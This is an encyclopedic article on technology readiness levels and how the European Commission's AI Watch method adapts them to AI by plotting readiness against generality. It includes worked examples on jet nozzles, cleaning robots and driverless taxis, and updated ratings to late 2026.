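# Technology readiness levels adapted to artificial intelligence

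## What technology readiness levels measure and why AI strains them

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) measure a technology's maturity on a scale from 1 to 9. The scale runs from TRL 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles behind the technology, to TRL 9, where the finished system has worked in real use. Space agencies, defence departments and research funders use the levels to decide which technologies can go into a larger project and which need more work first. Several adaptations of the scale to artificial intelligence (AI) have appeared since 2019, including one from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL).

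Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first version of the scale in 1974, with seven levels. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the agency formally defined the levels in 1989 and moved to nine in the 1990s. The original concern was how far researchers must develop a technology before they can transfer it effectively, which Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen (1988) discussed in *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems*. Mankins (1995), in the NASA white paper *Technology Readiness Levels*, gave each of the nine levels a description, an example and a rough indication of cost.

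The scale spread beyond space through weapons buying. In 1999 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that immature technology made cost overruns and delays more likely, and recommended wider use of TRLs. The Pentagon endorsed them in 2001. US law, as summarised in the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), now requires an official to certify that a major weapons programme's technology has worked in a "relevant environment" before the programme can pass one of its main approval points. ISO's *Space systems* (2013) made the scale an international standard, ISO 16290, written mainly for space hardware, and ISO confirmed it in 2024. The European Commission's *Technology readiness levels (TRL)* (2014) shortened the definitions to a few words each for Horizon 2020, its research funding programme, and removed nearly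 every mention of space.

### The nine levels

The table gives the Commission's wording. The grouping of environments follows the one used for AI in *AI Watch*, a Joint Research Centre report (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022). The last column summarizes what the Department of Defense asks assessors to look for in hardware.

| TRL | Definition | Test environment | Typical evidence |
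|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Laboratory | Published research on the principles |
| 2 | Technology concept formulated | Laboratory | Papers that outline an application and analyse it |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | Laboratory | Measurements on separate parts, compared with predictions |
| 4 | Technology validated in lab | Laboratory | Tests of the basic parts working together |
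| 5 | Technology validated in relevant environment | Relevant | Tests with realistic supporting equipment in simulated conditions |
| 6 | Technology demonstrated in relevant environment | Relevant | Tests of a prototype close to the final configuration |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in operational environment | Operational | Tests of a prototype in, say, an aircraft, a vehicle or space |
| 8 | System complete and qualified | Operational | Tests of the final system over the expected range of conditions |
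| 9 | Actual system proven in operational environment | Operational | Results from use under mission conditions |

"Laboratory" is a loose label for the first two rows, where the evidence may consist entirely of papers. The operational environment is the real setting where the system is meant to work. The relevant environment is between the laboratory and the operational environment, with test conditions that simulate or approximate real use.

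Definitions differ on how closely the test environment must match real conditions. ISO asks for the minimum subset of real conditions that will demonstrate the critical functions. NASA's systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, also refer to a subset, but one chosen to stress whatever is new. The Department of Defense wants stressing conditions that represent the full range of intended uses, and warns that a few demonstrations in favourable conditions are not enough. In the Joint Research Centre's rubric for AI, the environment need only be typical, "not necessarily stressing". The same test results could therefore meet one definition of TRL 6 and fall short of another. NASA's own pages also differ. The table in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* uses "operational" in its definition of TRL 6, where Mankins and the Department of Defense use "relevant".

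### A jet nozzle on the scale

The chevron nozzle is a jet-engine exhaust nozzle with a saw-toothed rim. The teeth smooth the mixing of hot air from the engine core with the cooler air around it, which reduces turbulence and therefore noise. NASA project manager Fay Collier said the design went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a pace Collier called almost meteoric. NASA has published the dates of the main tests but not their readiness levels, so the levels given here are an interpretation.

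The starting point (TRL 1) was the observation that notches that helped to disguise a fighter jet's infrared signature also made its engine quieter. In the 1990s Dennis Huff and colleagues at NASA's Glenn Research Center found that a sawtooth shape, or chevron, was more promising (TRL 2), and in spring 1997 the centre tested an array of designs in its acoustics laboratory (TRL 3 and 4). Engine makers liked the results but worried about lost thrust, so in 1998 NASA paid for engine tests of the 14 best designs, which showed that the chevron reduced thrust by 0.25% (TRL 5 and 6). In March 2001 a NASA Learjet with an experimental nozzle on one engine flew low over rows of microphones near Phoenix (TRL 7). Just over a year later the US aviation regulator began certifying the first commercial engine with chevrons (TRL 8), and that engine flew on a Bombardier regional jet in 2003 (TRL 9).

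Even in this simple case, an assessor has to use judgement. Chevrons entered airline service on a different engine from the Learjet's, and the Pentagon's TRL 7 requires a prototype of the planned system, so a strict assessor might have assigned only TRL 6. Progress was also less smooth than the list of dates suggests. James Bridges, who coordinated aircraft noise research at NASA, recalled that some early attempts increased noise and that researchers lacked the instruments to tell why.

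A device can run in its real setting without reaching the highest technology readiness level (TRL). *Notice of intent to participate in 2023 NASA Tech Showcase* (Burt, Iltchenko and colleagues, 2023) describes the Deep Space Atomic Clock, which keeps time with trapped mercury ions. The clock ran in low Earth orbit from 2019 to 2021, which brought the technology to TRL 7. It did not reach level 8 or 9 because the flight was a demonstration mission, and those levels are for the finished system.

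### What a level asserts and what it leaves out

An assessor who assigns a level states only that an item has worked in a particular kind of environment as of a particular date. Under the ISO standard, the level can fall if engineers put the same item into a more demanding system, or if a supplier's parts become obsolete and the knowledge of how to make them is lost. Assessors also rate improvements separately. NASA gives the example of the space shuttle's fuel cells, which were at TRL 9. An engineer's idea for a major improvement would begin at TRL 1, while the existing design would stay at TRL 9.

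Assessors assign a TRL by checking an item against requirements that somebody else has set. Those requirements may be modest, so a loud nozzle and a quiet one can both be at TRL 9. The Department of Defense states that TRLs "are not a measure of design validity". Safety affects the rating only as far as the requirements include it. ISO uses "critical function" to mean one whose technology still needs verification, and it warns readers not to confuse this with a safety-critical function. TRLs also do not measure whether people can operate the system. The department long had no measure for this, until its *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) announced a scale.

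Above all, a level doesn't indicate how long or expensive the next step will be, as ISO explicitly states. To address this gap, Mankins (1998) proposed a second scale in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)*. Its five grades reflect the chance that a normal research effort will succeed, from 99% at the easiest grade to 20% or less at the hardest, where the technology needs a fundamental breakthrough. Two technologies at TRL 3 can be at opposite ends of this second scale. NASA also uses a separate assessment, AD2, when it draws up preliminary cost and schedule plans.

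The steps between levels are also unequal. In the 1995 white paper, Mankins expected TRL 5 to cost several times as much as TRL 4, and TRL 8 to be the most expensive step for most new technologies. The numbers only rank maturity, so TRL 6 is not twice as mature as TRL 3, and nobody can estimate a completion date by extrapolating from past ratings without other evidence about difficulty.

### Four features of AI that strain the scale

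Software as such fits the scale reasonably well. In 1995, Mankins illustrated the scale with AI examples, placing a fuzzy-logic controller for avionics at TRL 4 and an AI tool in NASA's mission control at TRL 9. In the Department of Defense's separate table for software, test data are synthetic at TRL 2, partly representative at TRL 3, and fully representative at TRL 4.

AI developers usually report progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that research breakthroughs, which the field often identifies with good benchmark results, do not translate directly into technology that is ready for real use. In TRL terms, a benchmark run is a laboratory test. A record score alone supports roughly TRL 4, unless the tasks reproduce the conditions of use closely enough to count as a relevant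 environment. This gap between laboratory and field is ordinary, and the scale was built to expose it. The harder problems come from how AI systems get their behaviour and how people use them.

**Behaviour learned from data.** Engineers chose the chevron's shape and could study how it mixed the air. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from a training procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. No line of code determines how a speech recogniser trained only on recordings of adults will handle a child's voice, so its developers find out by trying it.

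The scale relies on prediction as well as testing. In NASA's table, a technology can leave each of levels 4 to 7 only when documented test results agree with analytical predictions. The Department of Defense lets a team test the most important uses and then extend the result to the others by accepted analysis. Aircraft designers have a body of theory for this work, while the makers of the speech recogniser mostly have more test recordings. Retraining adds to the difficulty because new examples can change what a model does while the code stays the same. By Mankins's rule, an upgrade starts over at whatever level suits it, so a company that retrains its model every month would also have to reassess it every month.

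A language model normally picks each word partly by chance, so the same request can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a coding agent completes a task in nine attempts out of ten, a single demonstration will probably succeed and look just like a demonstration of an agent that never fails. The agent would succeed ten times in a row only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

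A successful demonstration therefore shows that the agent can do the task, but it is weaker evidence of reliability than a successful test of a nozzle. If *n* independent runs all succeed, an assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The TRL definitions require successful tests but don't specify how many.

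**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, a bank trains a fraud filter on last year's transactions, and it works well at launch. Criminals then notice which payments it blocks and change their methods, so it catches less fraud even though the filter itself hasn't changed.

ISO allows a level to fall over time, but its examples are items that become hard to build again, and the bank could copy its filter perfectly. The definition of the environment is a bigger obstacle. For software, NASA defines the operational environment by the operational platform. By that definition, the filter is still in its original environment because it runs on the same computers. An AI version of the scale has to count the incoming data as part of the environment, and probably also has to give each rating an expiry date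 or a monitoring requirement.

Readiness levels are hard to assign to an AI system that has no single intended use. Under the ISO standard, assessors at the higher levels need to know the mission, the surrounding system and the operational environment. The nozzle had one use, but a general chatbot may summarise a lease for one person and debug a program for the next. Its developer cannot list the full range of uses that the Pentagon's definition of a relevant environment requires. The chatbot could deserve TRL 9 for drafting routine emails and a much lower level for giving legal advice without supervision. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues show that the problem arises even with one task, since a driverless train may be ready for an underground line but not for the general railway. They propose giving a technology several ratings, one for each step from narrow to broad use.

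The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, although definitions vary. Its "mission" would be almost anything a person can do with their mind, so an assessor would first have to decide which tasks and settings count. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effects, as AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system might qualify without matching people at everything, and no test environment could reproduce those effects in advance.

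## The European Commission's AI Watch method: readiness plotted against generality

The idea of giving one technology several readiness ratings comes from AI Watch, a service the European Commission used to monitor AI in Europe from 2018 to 2022. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, built AI Watch with DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. AI Watch said that policymakers need accurate forecasts and timelines to act before a technology arrives, and it listed readiness analysis among its ways of following AI's progress.

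Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Emilia Gómez at the Joint Research Centre and José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València set out the method in December 2020 in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers twelve technologies. The three presented the same method in 2021 in *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels*, published in the journal *Telematics and Informatics*. They acknowledged funding from DG CONNECT and the Joint Research Centre for the AI Watch work, and from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, for Hernández-Orallo. The enlarged edition of the 2020 report, published in May 2022, has nine authors and covers sixteen technologies. It revises the older ratings but describes the method in almost the same words.

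The two editions are for researchers and companies applying for grants, who need to work out which TRL their project can reach, and for officials judging how far a proposal really gets. Both editions leave deployment costs, regulatory delays and public acceptance out of scope, though their TRL 8 does include certification by regulators.

### The nine levels and the rubric

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues kept the nine levels and the Commission's short definitions. They considered a "TRL 0" for fundamental research but decided against it, so TRL 1 is the lowest rating on any chart. TRL 1 therefore covers some work that may not have reached applied research, which is how they describe common-sense reasoning in expert systems (programs that draw conclusions from stored expert knowledge).

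People in other fields have rewritten the levels to suit their work, but the AI Watch team used a standard rubric and added worked examples for other assessors to imitate. The rubric, in the appendix of both editions, is adapted from "TRL calculators" from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Each level has a question, a short description and a list of characteristics, 68 in all. From TRL 2 to TRL 4 the test data progress from synthetic to representative, much as in the Department of Defense's table for software. By TRL 6 a prototype can handle large, realistic problems. TRL 7 adds tests of each software interface under stressed and anomalous conditions. The list for TRL 8 includes thorough debugging and licences from regulators, and at TRL 9 the system is installed and in use.

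These items are mostly milestones of a conventional software project. None sets an acceptable error rate or deals with retraining or distribution shift. The lists also get shorter at the highest levels, with seven items across TRL 8 and 9 combined, compared with twelve at TRL 4 alone. The method has no rule for how many items a technology must satisfy to earn a level, so two careful assessors could tick the same items and still assign different levels.

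TRL 7 requires a prototype in the operational environment, but the rubric's list of TRL 7 characteristics includes a prototype demonstrated in an "actual or simulated operational environment". An assessor who relies on that item could award TRL 7 for a good simulation, which elsewhere in the rubric is evidence for TRL 6.

### Adding a generality axis

The AI Watch method's main addition to the TRL scale is a second axis, generality. It is based on the argument that nobody can sensibly assign TRL 3 or TRL 7 to machine translation without specifying the kinds of text, the number of languages and the amount of human help. The readiness-versus-generality chart plots the highest TRL that a technology has reached at each generality level, from narrow to broad use.

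The AI Watch report considered a simpler method in which assessors divide a technology into niches and rate each one separately. A window-cleaning robot would get one rating and a pool-cleaning robot another, and progress would mean more niches with high ratings. But developers could achieve high ratings in every niche with specialised products, without ever making a more general one.

In the AI Watch method, each generality level is supposed to contain the one below it. If S₁ is the set of tasks and conditions at level 1, then S₂ includes everything in S₁ and more, and S₃ includes everything in S₂. Mathematicians call this a total order because, of any two levels, one is always broader.

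Because of this nesting, a system that is ready for everything in S₂ is also ready for everything in S₁, so the best rating at level 2 can't be higher than the best rating at level 1. If assessors apply the rule strictly, the line on the chart can stay level or fall, but it can never rise. AI Watch doesn't spell this out, and it presents the pattern of high TRLs for narrow uses and lower ones for broad uses as something the charts reveal. Part of that pattern follows from the nesting, and evidence is needed to show where the line falls and how far.

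A generality level usually covers the range of situations a technology can handle and the variety of conditions in which it can handle them, such as background noise or poor image quality. It therefore includes some of what a plain TRL leaves out. For example, an assessor who writes "speech in a noisy street" into a level has at least stated what data the system must cope with.

Generality can be hard to measure on a single axis. For speech recognition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mention vocabulary size and number of languages as separate parameters. If one program recognises 100,000 words of English and another recognises 500 words in each of twenty languages, there is no natural way to rank them, because neither covers everything the other does. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accept that some technologies don't reduce neatly to one dimension, but advise looking for a workable scale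 anyway.

### From a technology to a set of ratings

Work on a chart starts with the choice of a technology. The authors divide AI into seven categories:

- knowledge representation and reasoning
- learning
- communication
- perception
- planning
- physical interaction, or robotics
- social and collaborative intelligence

The AI Watch researchers pick at least one example from each category of AI and treat virtual assistants, which draw on several categories, separately. They chose the examples mainly from their own knowledge of the field, with some use of figures on research activity, and they call the selection representative rather than exhaustive. They also use "technology" loosely to mean a method, an application such as machine translation, a single product or a software platform.

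The next step is to define the generality levels. There is no standard scale, so the 2020 report looks to the scientific and industrial literature for milestones in the technology's history. In a few cases it borrows an existing scale. For cars, it uses the six well-known levels of driving automation, from no automation to full automation. These are convenient, but they describe how much a human driver has to do, which isn't the same as how many situations the car can handle. The report acknowledges that a scale of driving situations, from simple trips to complex ones, would have been possible.

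The authors then use the rubric to rate each level by what the most advanced research team or company has achieved. They justify this rule by arguing that digital technology spreads fast. Competitors can read published papers, download open-source code and hire each other's staff, so others will soon copy what one group can do. That argument is much weaker for robots, where a competitor also has to build the hardware, and for companies that keep their methods secret. The rule also makes the ratings less informative for one of the report's main audiences, because a chart may show TRL 9 on the strength of a large company's product when a university group applying for a grant in the same area is starting from TRL 3.

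Each point on the charts represents the best team in its best domain. One of the technologies is learning by demonstration, in which a program learns a task from recordings of somebody doing it. At the second generality level, where the program has only a few examples to learn from, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues base the rating on spreadsheet automation. They note that other domains are less advanced, but they plot the maximum, as they do on all the charts. A high point at a broad-sounding level therefore does not necessarily mean that the technology works across that level.

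Finally, a panel of specialists applies the rubric and comments on the draft ratings. In 2020 the panel had sixteen members, each with expertise in at least one of the technologies or areas. The authors call it independent, but ten members worked at the Universitat Politècnica de València, as did Hernández-Orallo, and four at the Commission, as did the other two authors. One panel member, Carlos Monserrat, is also an author of the 2022 edition. The check therefore came mostly from colleagues, though that doesn't make the ratings wrong. The authors say they would like other groups to repeat the exercise, and suggest the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before they revise.

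The authors draw vertical error bars where they or the panel could not settle on one readiness level, for reasons that include missing information, vague definitions and small disagreements among experts. The bars are not statistical confidence intervals, and in some charts they represent differences among systems. For one generality level of expert systems, the authors attribute the range partly to some systems being prototypes and others commercial products. That variety should not matter under the best-team rule, because the most mature product should set the rating. A reader can't tell from the bar alone whether experts disagreed about one system or the generality level contains many different ones.

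### A chart for robot cleaners

Home cleaning robots are the clearest illustration of the method. The ratings below are the same in both editions.

| Generality level | Examples | Highest TRL | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specialised cleaning | Vacuuming, mopping, washing windows, cleaning a pool | 9 | Products on sale and in many homes |
| 2. Specialised cleaning with varied objects | Folding laundry, ironing, moving ornaments and putting them back | 3 | Prototypes that fold laundry or iron clothes |
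| 3. General cleaning | One robot that does many household chores | 1 | Nothing that supports a higher rating |

Readiness is easy to assess at level 1 because round robots that vacuum floors are an ordinary consumer product, so the system has clearly been installed and deployed. Manufacturers have improved these robots so that they can map a room, avoid stairs and plan an efficient route, and some respond to spoken commands. These improvements don't make the robots more general, because they still can't pick anything up.

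Level 2 is different because household objects vary so much. Clothes come in many shapes, and beds vary in size and position. AI Watch found prototypes for folding and ironing, while bed-making and bathroom-cleaning robots were less advanced. It assigned TRL 3 because its best-case rule disregards the weaker examples.

The TRL 3 rating for laundry-folding robots looks a little strict by the paper's own rubric. TRL 3 covers separate parts that developers have not yet integrated, but a laundry-folding robot has to see a garment, work out its shape and move its arms, all in one system. A laboratory demonstration of parts working together matches the description of TRL 4. The paper doesn't match its evidence to particular items in the rubric, so readers can't tell why the rating stops at 3.

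The final level of generality requires a single machine that does many chores. It need not look like a person or use a broom, and the AI Watch report suggests that it might even replace the dishwasher in a small flat. The report gives no evidence that such a machine is above TRL 1.

To draw the chart, an assessor puts the three generality levels along the horizontal axis and the nine TRLs up the vertical axis, marks the TRL at each generality level (here 9, 3 and 1), and joins the points. The AI Watch report regards AI as transformative when it reaches the top right corner, where a broad technology is also fully ready. Robot vacuums have reached TRL 9 without changing society, but a general cleaning robot at TRL 9 would affect millions of jobs.

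The example also breaks the nesting rule, under which a level 2 robot must be able to do the level 1 jobs as well. Its level 2 robots still have a single purpose, so a machine that folds laundry doesn't have to vacuum the floor. Level 2 is therefore a group of harder tasks that does not contain level 1, and the laundry prototypes would not qualify. The chart is still a sensible summary of where cleaning robots stood.

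### Steep and flat curves

According to the AI Watch report, a steep drop in readiness suggests that the next generality level needs fundamental research. The report compares this with benchmarks, where researchers can usually raise a score from 70% to 80% by steady work, whereas moving a technology from TRL 1 to TRL 7 often takes a new idea. The cleaning robots fit this interpretation well, because better floor mapping would not enable a robot vacuum cleaner to fold a shirt.

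They consider flat curves more promising, since a technology that is about equally mature across several levels of generality seems to have its basic ideas in place. If the curve is flat but stays at medium TRLs, they suspect that the remaining obstacles are safety, usability or public expectations. But they also point out that if a technology has not reached TRL 9 at any level of generality, it has no successful product, and so perhaps no industry with money to spend on improving it. They treat self-driving cars as an exception, because large carmakers already existed and could pay for the research.

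The AI Watch report presents these readings as hints and recommends looking at each case separately. A low rating doesn't always mean a long wait, particularly when the company that does the research also owns the product. In one of the report's examples, BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, went from a new technique to a working part of Google's search engine in less than a year.

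A steep drop can have causes other than missing science. According to the AI Watch study, manufacturers of cleaning robots were competing on video calls and voice assistants instead of working on the ability to handle objects. Weak commercial interest in level 2 would produce the same chart as a hard research problem there.

The slope of the connecting lines has no numerical meaning because both axes are ordinal. Generality levels, like TRLs, are ranked without a defined distance between them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues say that a grid would represent the data more accurately than a plot, and that the points along the connecting lines may mean nothing.

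### What can be compared across charts

The method's greatest weakness is that someone has to invent a new generality axis for each technology, and the choice of axis affects the shape of the curve. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that a steep curve may become flatter if an assessor divides one level into two or three.

In the cleaning robot example, an assessor could add a generality level between 1 and 2 for robots that vacuum and also pick up socks and small toys. If the best of these deserved TRL 6, the ratings would change from 9, 3, 1 to 9, 6, 3, 1. The largest drop would shrink from six TRLs to three, and the technology would look much more promising, although no robot had improved. Merging levels 2 and 3 could make it look less promising, because the ratings would be 9 and 1 if the assessor kept the requirement for a general robot.

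The AI Watch report presents this flexibility as an advantage because an intermediate level can give developers a reachable target. It argues that the robot vacuum was such a step, small but enough to create companies, customers and money for further research. This is a good argument for using the charts to plan research, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether text recognition is further from general use than facial recognition. The answer may depend on how finely someone divided the generality axis.

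Some comparisons are still valid. Within one chart, an assessor can say that cleaning tasks with varied objects are less mature than floor cleaning. If the definitions stay fixed, a second chart of the same technology a few years later can show which levels have changed. Across different technologies, at least the TRL axis uses the same rubric, so an assessor can fairly compare statements that specify their scope, for example that robots for vacuuming are in commercial use while robots for ironing are prototypes.

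Each technology has its own generality scale, so the same level means different things on different charts. Level 3 for a cleaning robot means one machine for many chores, while level 3 on the automation scale for cars means a system that drives under limited conditions with a person ready to take over. The scale for cleaning robots has three levels and the one for cars has six. It therefore makes no sense to average the TRLs on each chart, rank technologies by slope or call two technologies equally general because both are at level 3. The AI Watch report encourages some of these comparisons by putting all its charts in one figure and suggesting that technologies be compared by the highest generality level that has reached TRL 9.

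The AI Watch report suggests that each research community agree on its own generality scale, which would stop assessors from choosing a scale to suit the result they want. But different fields, such as translation and cleaning robots, would still lack a common scale.

### Deriving readiness from benchmarks

The ratings depend on expert judgement, and AI Watch wanted something more quantitative. It considered patents and sales, but thought these would not be enough on their own, partly because they describe the past. Benchmarks seemed more useful because AI researchers already produce many scores, and a benchmark's test conditions can resemble one of the environments in the TRL definitions.

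They suggest that Atari video games could count as a simulated environment and provide evidence for TRL 5 or 6, depending on whether researchers test a component or a complete autonomous system. Benchmarks for self-driving cars might qualify as operational testing platforms and provide evidence for TRL 7. Some competitions on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model, use real cases, and they think the winning models could be evidence for TRL 8.

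The Kaggle suggestion is too generous. In the method's rubric, TRL 8 involves a final architecture, thorough debugging and regulatory approval. Testing a model on a company's past records is more relevant because the data are real, but good predictions on them don't show that the model meets any of those requirements.

Even with a well-chosen benchmark, assessors must decide what score is good enough. The AI Watch report gives the example of a face recognition system that scores 70%. That may be useful for some purposes, and one could argue for TRL 7. But if nearly all the errors occur with noisy pictures, the system is ready for clear pictures and useless for noisy ones, which makes it a narrower technology than its score suggests. The report therefore proposes a much higher threshold, such as 99%.

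Suppose every error falls in one group of pictures that makes up a share *p* of the test. If the overall error rate is *e*, the accuracy within that group is 1 − *e*/*p*. When noisy pictures are 30% of the test and the overall score is 70%, the system gets every noisy picture wrong (1 − 0.30/0.30 = 0). Raising the overall score to 99% lifts the worst possible accuracy on those pictures to about 97%, which solves the problem in the example.

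A 99% average can hide failures on small groups of cases. If photographs taken at night are 2% of the test, a system could score 99% overall and still get half of them wrong. If they are 1%, it could fail on all of them. An assessor would therefore need separate scores for the conditions that the generality level includes, as well as the average. The right threshold also depends on the purpose, since 99% is more than anybody needs from a program that recommends films and far too little for one that detects pedestrians. The AI Watch report notes that suitable measures vary with the application and can conflict.

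Martínez-Plumed and colleagues raise another difficulty that no threshold can fix. Developers may tune a system to a benchmark until it does well on the test but badly on the real problem, in which case it might earn TRL 7 and never reach TRL 9. The researchers planned to collect information about benchmarks in the AIcollaboratory, a Joint Research Centre project for comparing AI systems, and use it to work out which tests support which levels. They left the full mapping for future work in 2020 and again in the 2022 edition, although they used benchmark evidence informally in some ratings.

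### Funding calls and narrow projects

The generality axis also responds to the way research funders use TRLs. Many European funding calls, especially since Horizon 2020, ask applicants to reach a particular level. The AI Watch report considers this reasonable when the aim is a marketable product by the end of the project, but describes a perverse incentive in other cases. The easiest way to reach a high TRL is to narrow the problem, so a research group may choose one favourable domain, add special adjustments until the demonstration works and report success. The result may be of little use anywhere else.

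They are particularly worried about funding calls for early-stage research, such as the Commission's Future and Emerging Technologies scheme, which aims to find new principles. Publicity makes the incentive worse. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a human master at the board game Go, it attracted more public attention than the later papers, which took a larger step in generality by extending its techniques to other board games and removing the built-in human knowledge.

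TRLs play a large part in how Europe describes its research spending. ERA-LEARN's *EC Report on Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) to analyse Technology Progression* summarises a Commission study of Horizon Europe, the programme that followed Horizon 2020. Most projects begin at TRL 1 to 3, and almost half reach TRL 6 to 8 by the end. In one group of European partnerships, projects at TRL 5 to 7 account for 86% of the funding. These figures cover all technologies and don't measure how broad each demonstration was, so they can't confirm that applicants are narrowing their projects. The AI Watch report has no data on this either, and its warning rests on a plausible argument about incentives.

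Under the AI Watch method, projects can still start small. According to the AI Watch report, methods developed for one domain sometimes spread to others, and applicants need only make the case for this openly so that evaluators can judge it. The report also describes the opposite risk, that a project promising too much generality may end up pursuing a vague notion of "artificial general intelligence" that nobody can properly evaluate. A call for proposals in the spirit of the method would specify both readiness and generality. For a cleaning robot, it would name the chores, the objects and the kinds of home along with the TRL.

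## What AI Watch rated and how the ratings have aged

In the 2022 edition of their report, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that narrow AI technologies can reach high TRLs, while "high TRLs are still out of reach for more general capabilities". Enough time has passed to check that conclusion against events. The table covers five of their sixteen technologies. Massive multi-modal models, one of the five, are large neural networks that handle text together with pictures, sound or other kinds of data.

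The last column is an interpretation, not an AI Watch rating. It applies AI Watch's rubric and best-team rule to the situation in late 2026, so one system in real use is enough for TRL 9.

| Technology | Generality level | 2020 | 2022 | Late 2026 (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | 1. Narrow, fixed knowledge, entered by hand | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| | 2. Narrow knowledge that changes or is uncertain | 5–9 | 5–9 | 9 |
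| | 3. Broad knowledge, common sense, awareness of its own limits | 1 | 1 | 9 for broad knowledge, otherwise undecided |
| Machine translation | 1–2. A person and a program share the work | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| | 3. Fully automatic, low quality | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| | 4. Fully automatic, high quality, restricted subjects | 1–3 | 1–3 | 9 |
| | 5. Fully automatic, high quality, any subject | 1 | 1 | 6–9 |
| Speech recognition | 1. A limited set of voice commands | 9 | 9 | 9 |
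| | 2. Large vocabulary, restricted subjects | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| | 3. Free speech in restricted contexts, with noise, accents and several speakers | 3–7 | 3–7 | 9 |
| | 4. As good as a native speaker, in many languages and any conditions | 1–3 | 1–3 | Undecided |
| Multi-modal models | 1. Language tasks across subjects and languages | Not rated | "High" | 9 |
| | 2. Tasks that involve images, sound and other inputs | Not rated | 3–5 | 9 |
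| | 3. Reasoning and common sense | Not rated | 1–3 | 9 in the best domains, otherwise undecided |
| Self-driving cars | 0–2. The driver drives or supervises | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| | 3. The car drives in set conditions, and a person takes over on request | 8 | 5–9, average 7 | 9 |
| | 4. The car drives in set conditions, and nobody has to take over | 5–7 | 4–7, mostly 5 | 9 |
| | 5. The car drives wherever a skilled driver could | 1–3 | 4 | Undecided |

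### What changed between 2020 and 2022

Only the ratings for self-driving cars changed between the two editions. The ratings for expert systems, translation and speech recognition are identical, and so is most of the text that supports them. The 2022 edition added multi-modal models.

In 2020, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated cars with level 3 driving automation at TRL 8. Audi and others had announced such cars for 2018, but legal, technical and business problems kept them off the market. The chart's caption contradicts the text, listing levels 3 and 4 together at TRL 5 to 7.

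In 2022 the team looked at individual features instead. Honda had won approval in Japan for a system that drives in traffic jams, and the team rated that system TRL 9. It rated systems for faster motorway driving TRL 5 to 7. The team then gave an average rating of TRL 7, although under the method's own rule Honda's system should have set the rating at 9.

Level 5 rose to TRL 4, largely because companies were testing their software on millions of simulated situations. In the same passage the team calls level 5 "somewhat ill-defined" and doubts that anyone can estimate its readiness reliably.

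It is also unclear what date the 2022 ratings refer to. The method section still describes each one as the best result "as per 2020", and the discussion still mentions twelve technologies, although the new edition has sixteen. Yet some of the evidence is from 2021, such as DALL-E, an OpenAI model that draws pictures from written descriptions, and the driverless shuttles that Toyota ran at the Tokyo Olympics. A rating could therefore describe any point from 2020 to early 2022, which makes it harder to measure how fast a technology moved afterwards.

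### Driverless taxis

The evidence is best for level 4 driving. At this level a car does all the driving within defined conditions, such as a mapped area, a speed range or good weather. If it reaches the limits of those conditions, it must bring itself to a safe state without help from a user.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated level 4 at TRL 4 to 7, with most systems at 5. They argued that no commercial level 4 system existed, because only Germany had a legal framework for one, and it had only just adopted it. A few paragraphs later, they reported that Alphabet's Waymo had been running driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. They described this as one of the greatest achievements in autonomous driving so far, but noted that the fleet was small and the streets were easy to drive on.

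Those reservations don't affect the rating, because level 4 allows the operator to choose easy streets. Members of the public could order a ride in a car with no driver, so the system was deployed in its operational environment, which is TRL 9 under the rubric. A strict assessor might have given it TRL 8 until the service had a longer record, but a usual value of 5 was too low given the report's own evidence.

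Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month, it set out to add almost 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

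*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the more detailed figures that California's regulator publishes. Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or 51,000 a day. Over the third quarter it reported 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles, a rate of 6.0 per million miles. The regulator counts any contact as a collision, however slight.

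Hubbard also documents how much the service still depends on people and favourable conditions. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and began to return to them at the end of July. Its remote staff helped cars 161,824 times during the quarter, about once every 200 miles. The service still qualifies as level 4, because an operator may remove freeways from its permitted conditions and the definition rules out reliance on a user in the car, not on staff in an office. But "nobody has to take over" doesn't mean that no human is involved.

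Progress towards level 5 is much harder to judge. According to the 2022 edition, levels 4 and 5 differ only in the size of the set of conditions, so each new city is a step towards level 5, but nobody has said how many conditions would be enough. Waymo still offers rides only inside defined areas. Some driver-assistance systems work on most roads, and a generous assessor might call them prototypes of level 5, although the person supervising them does part of the job that level 5 assigns to the car.

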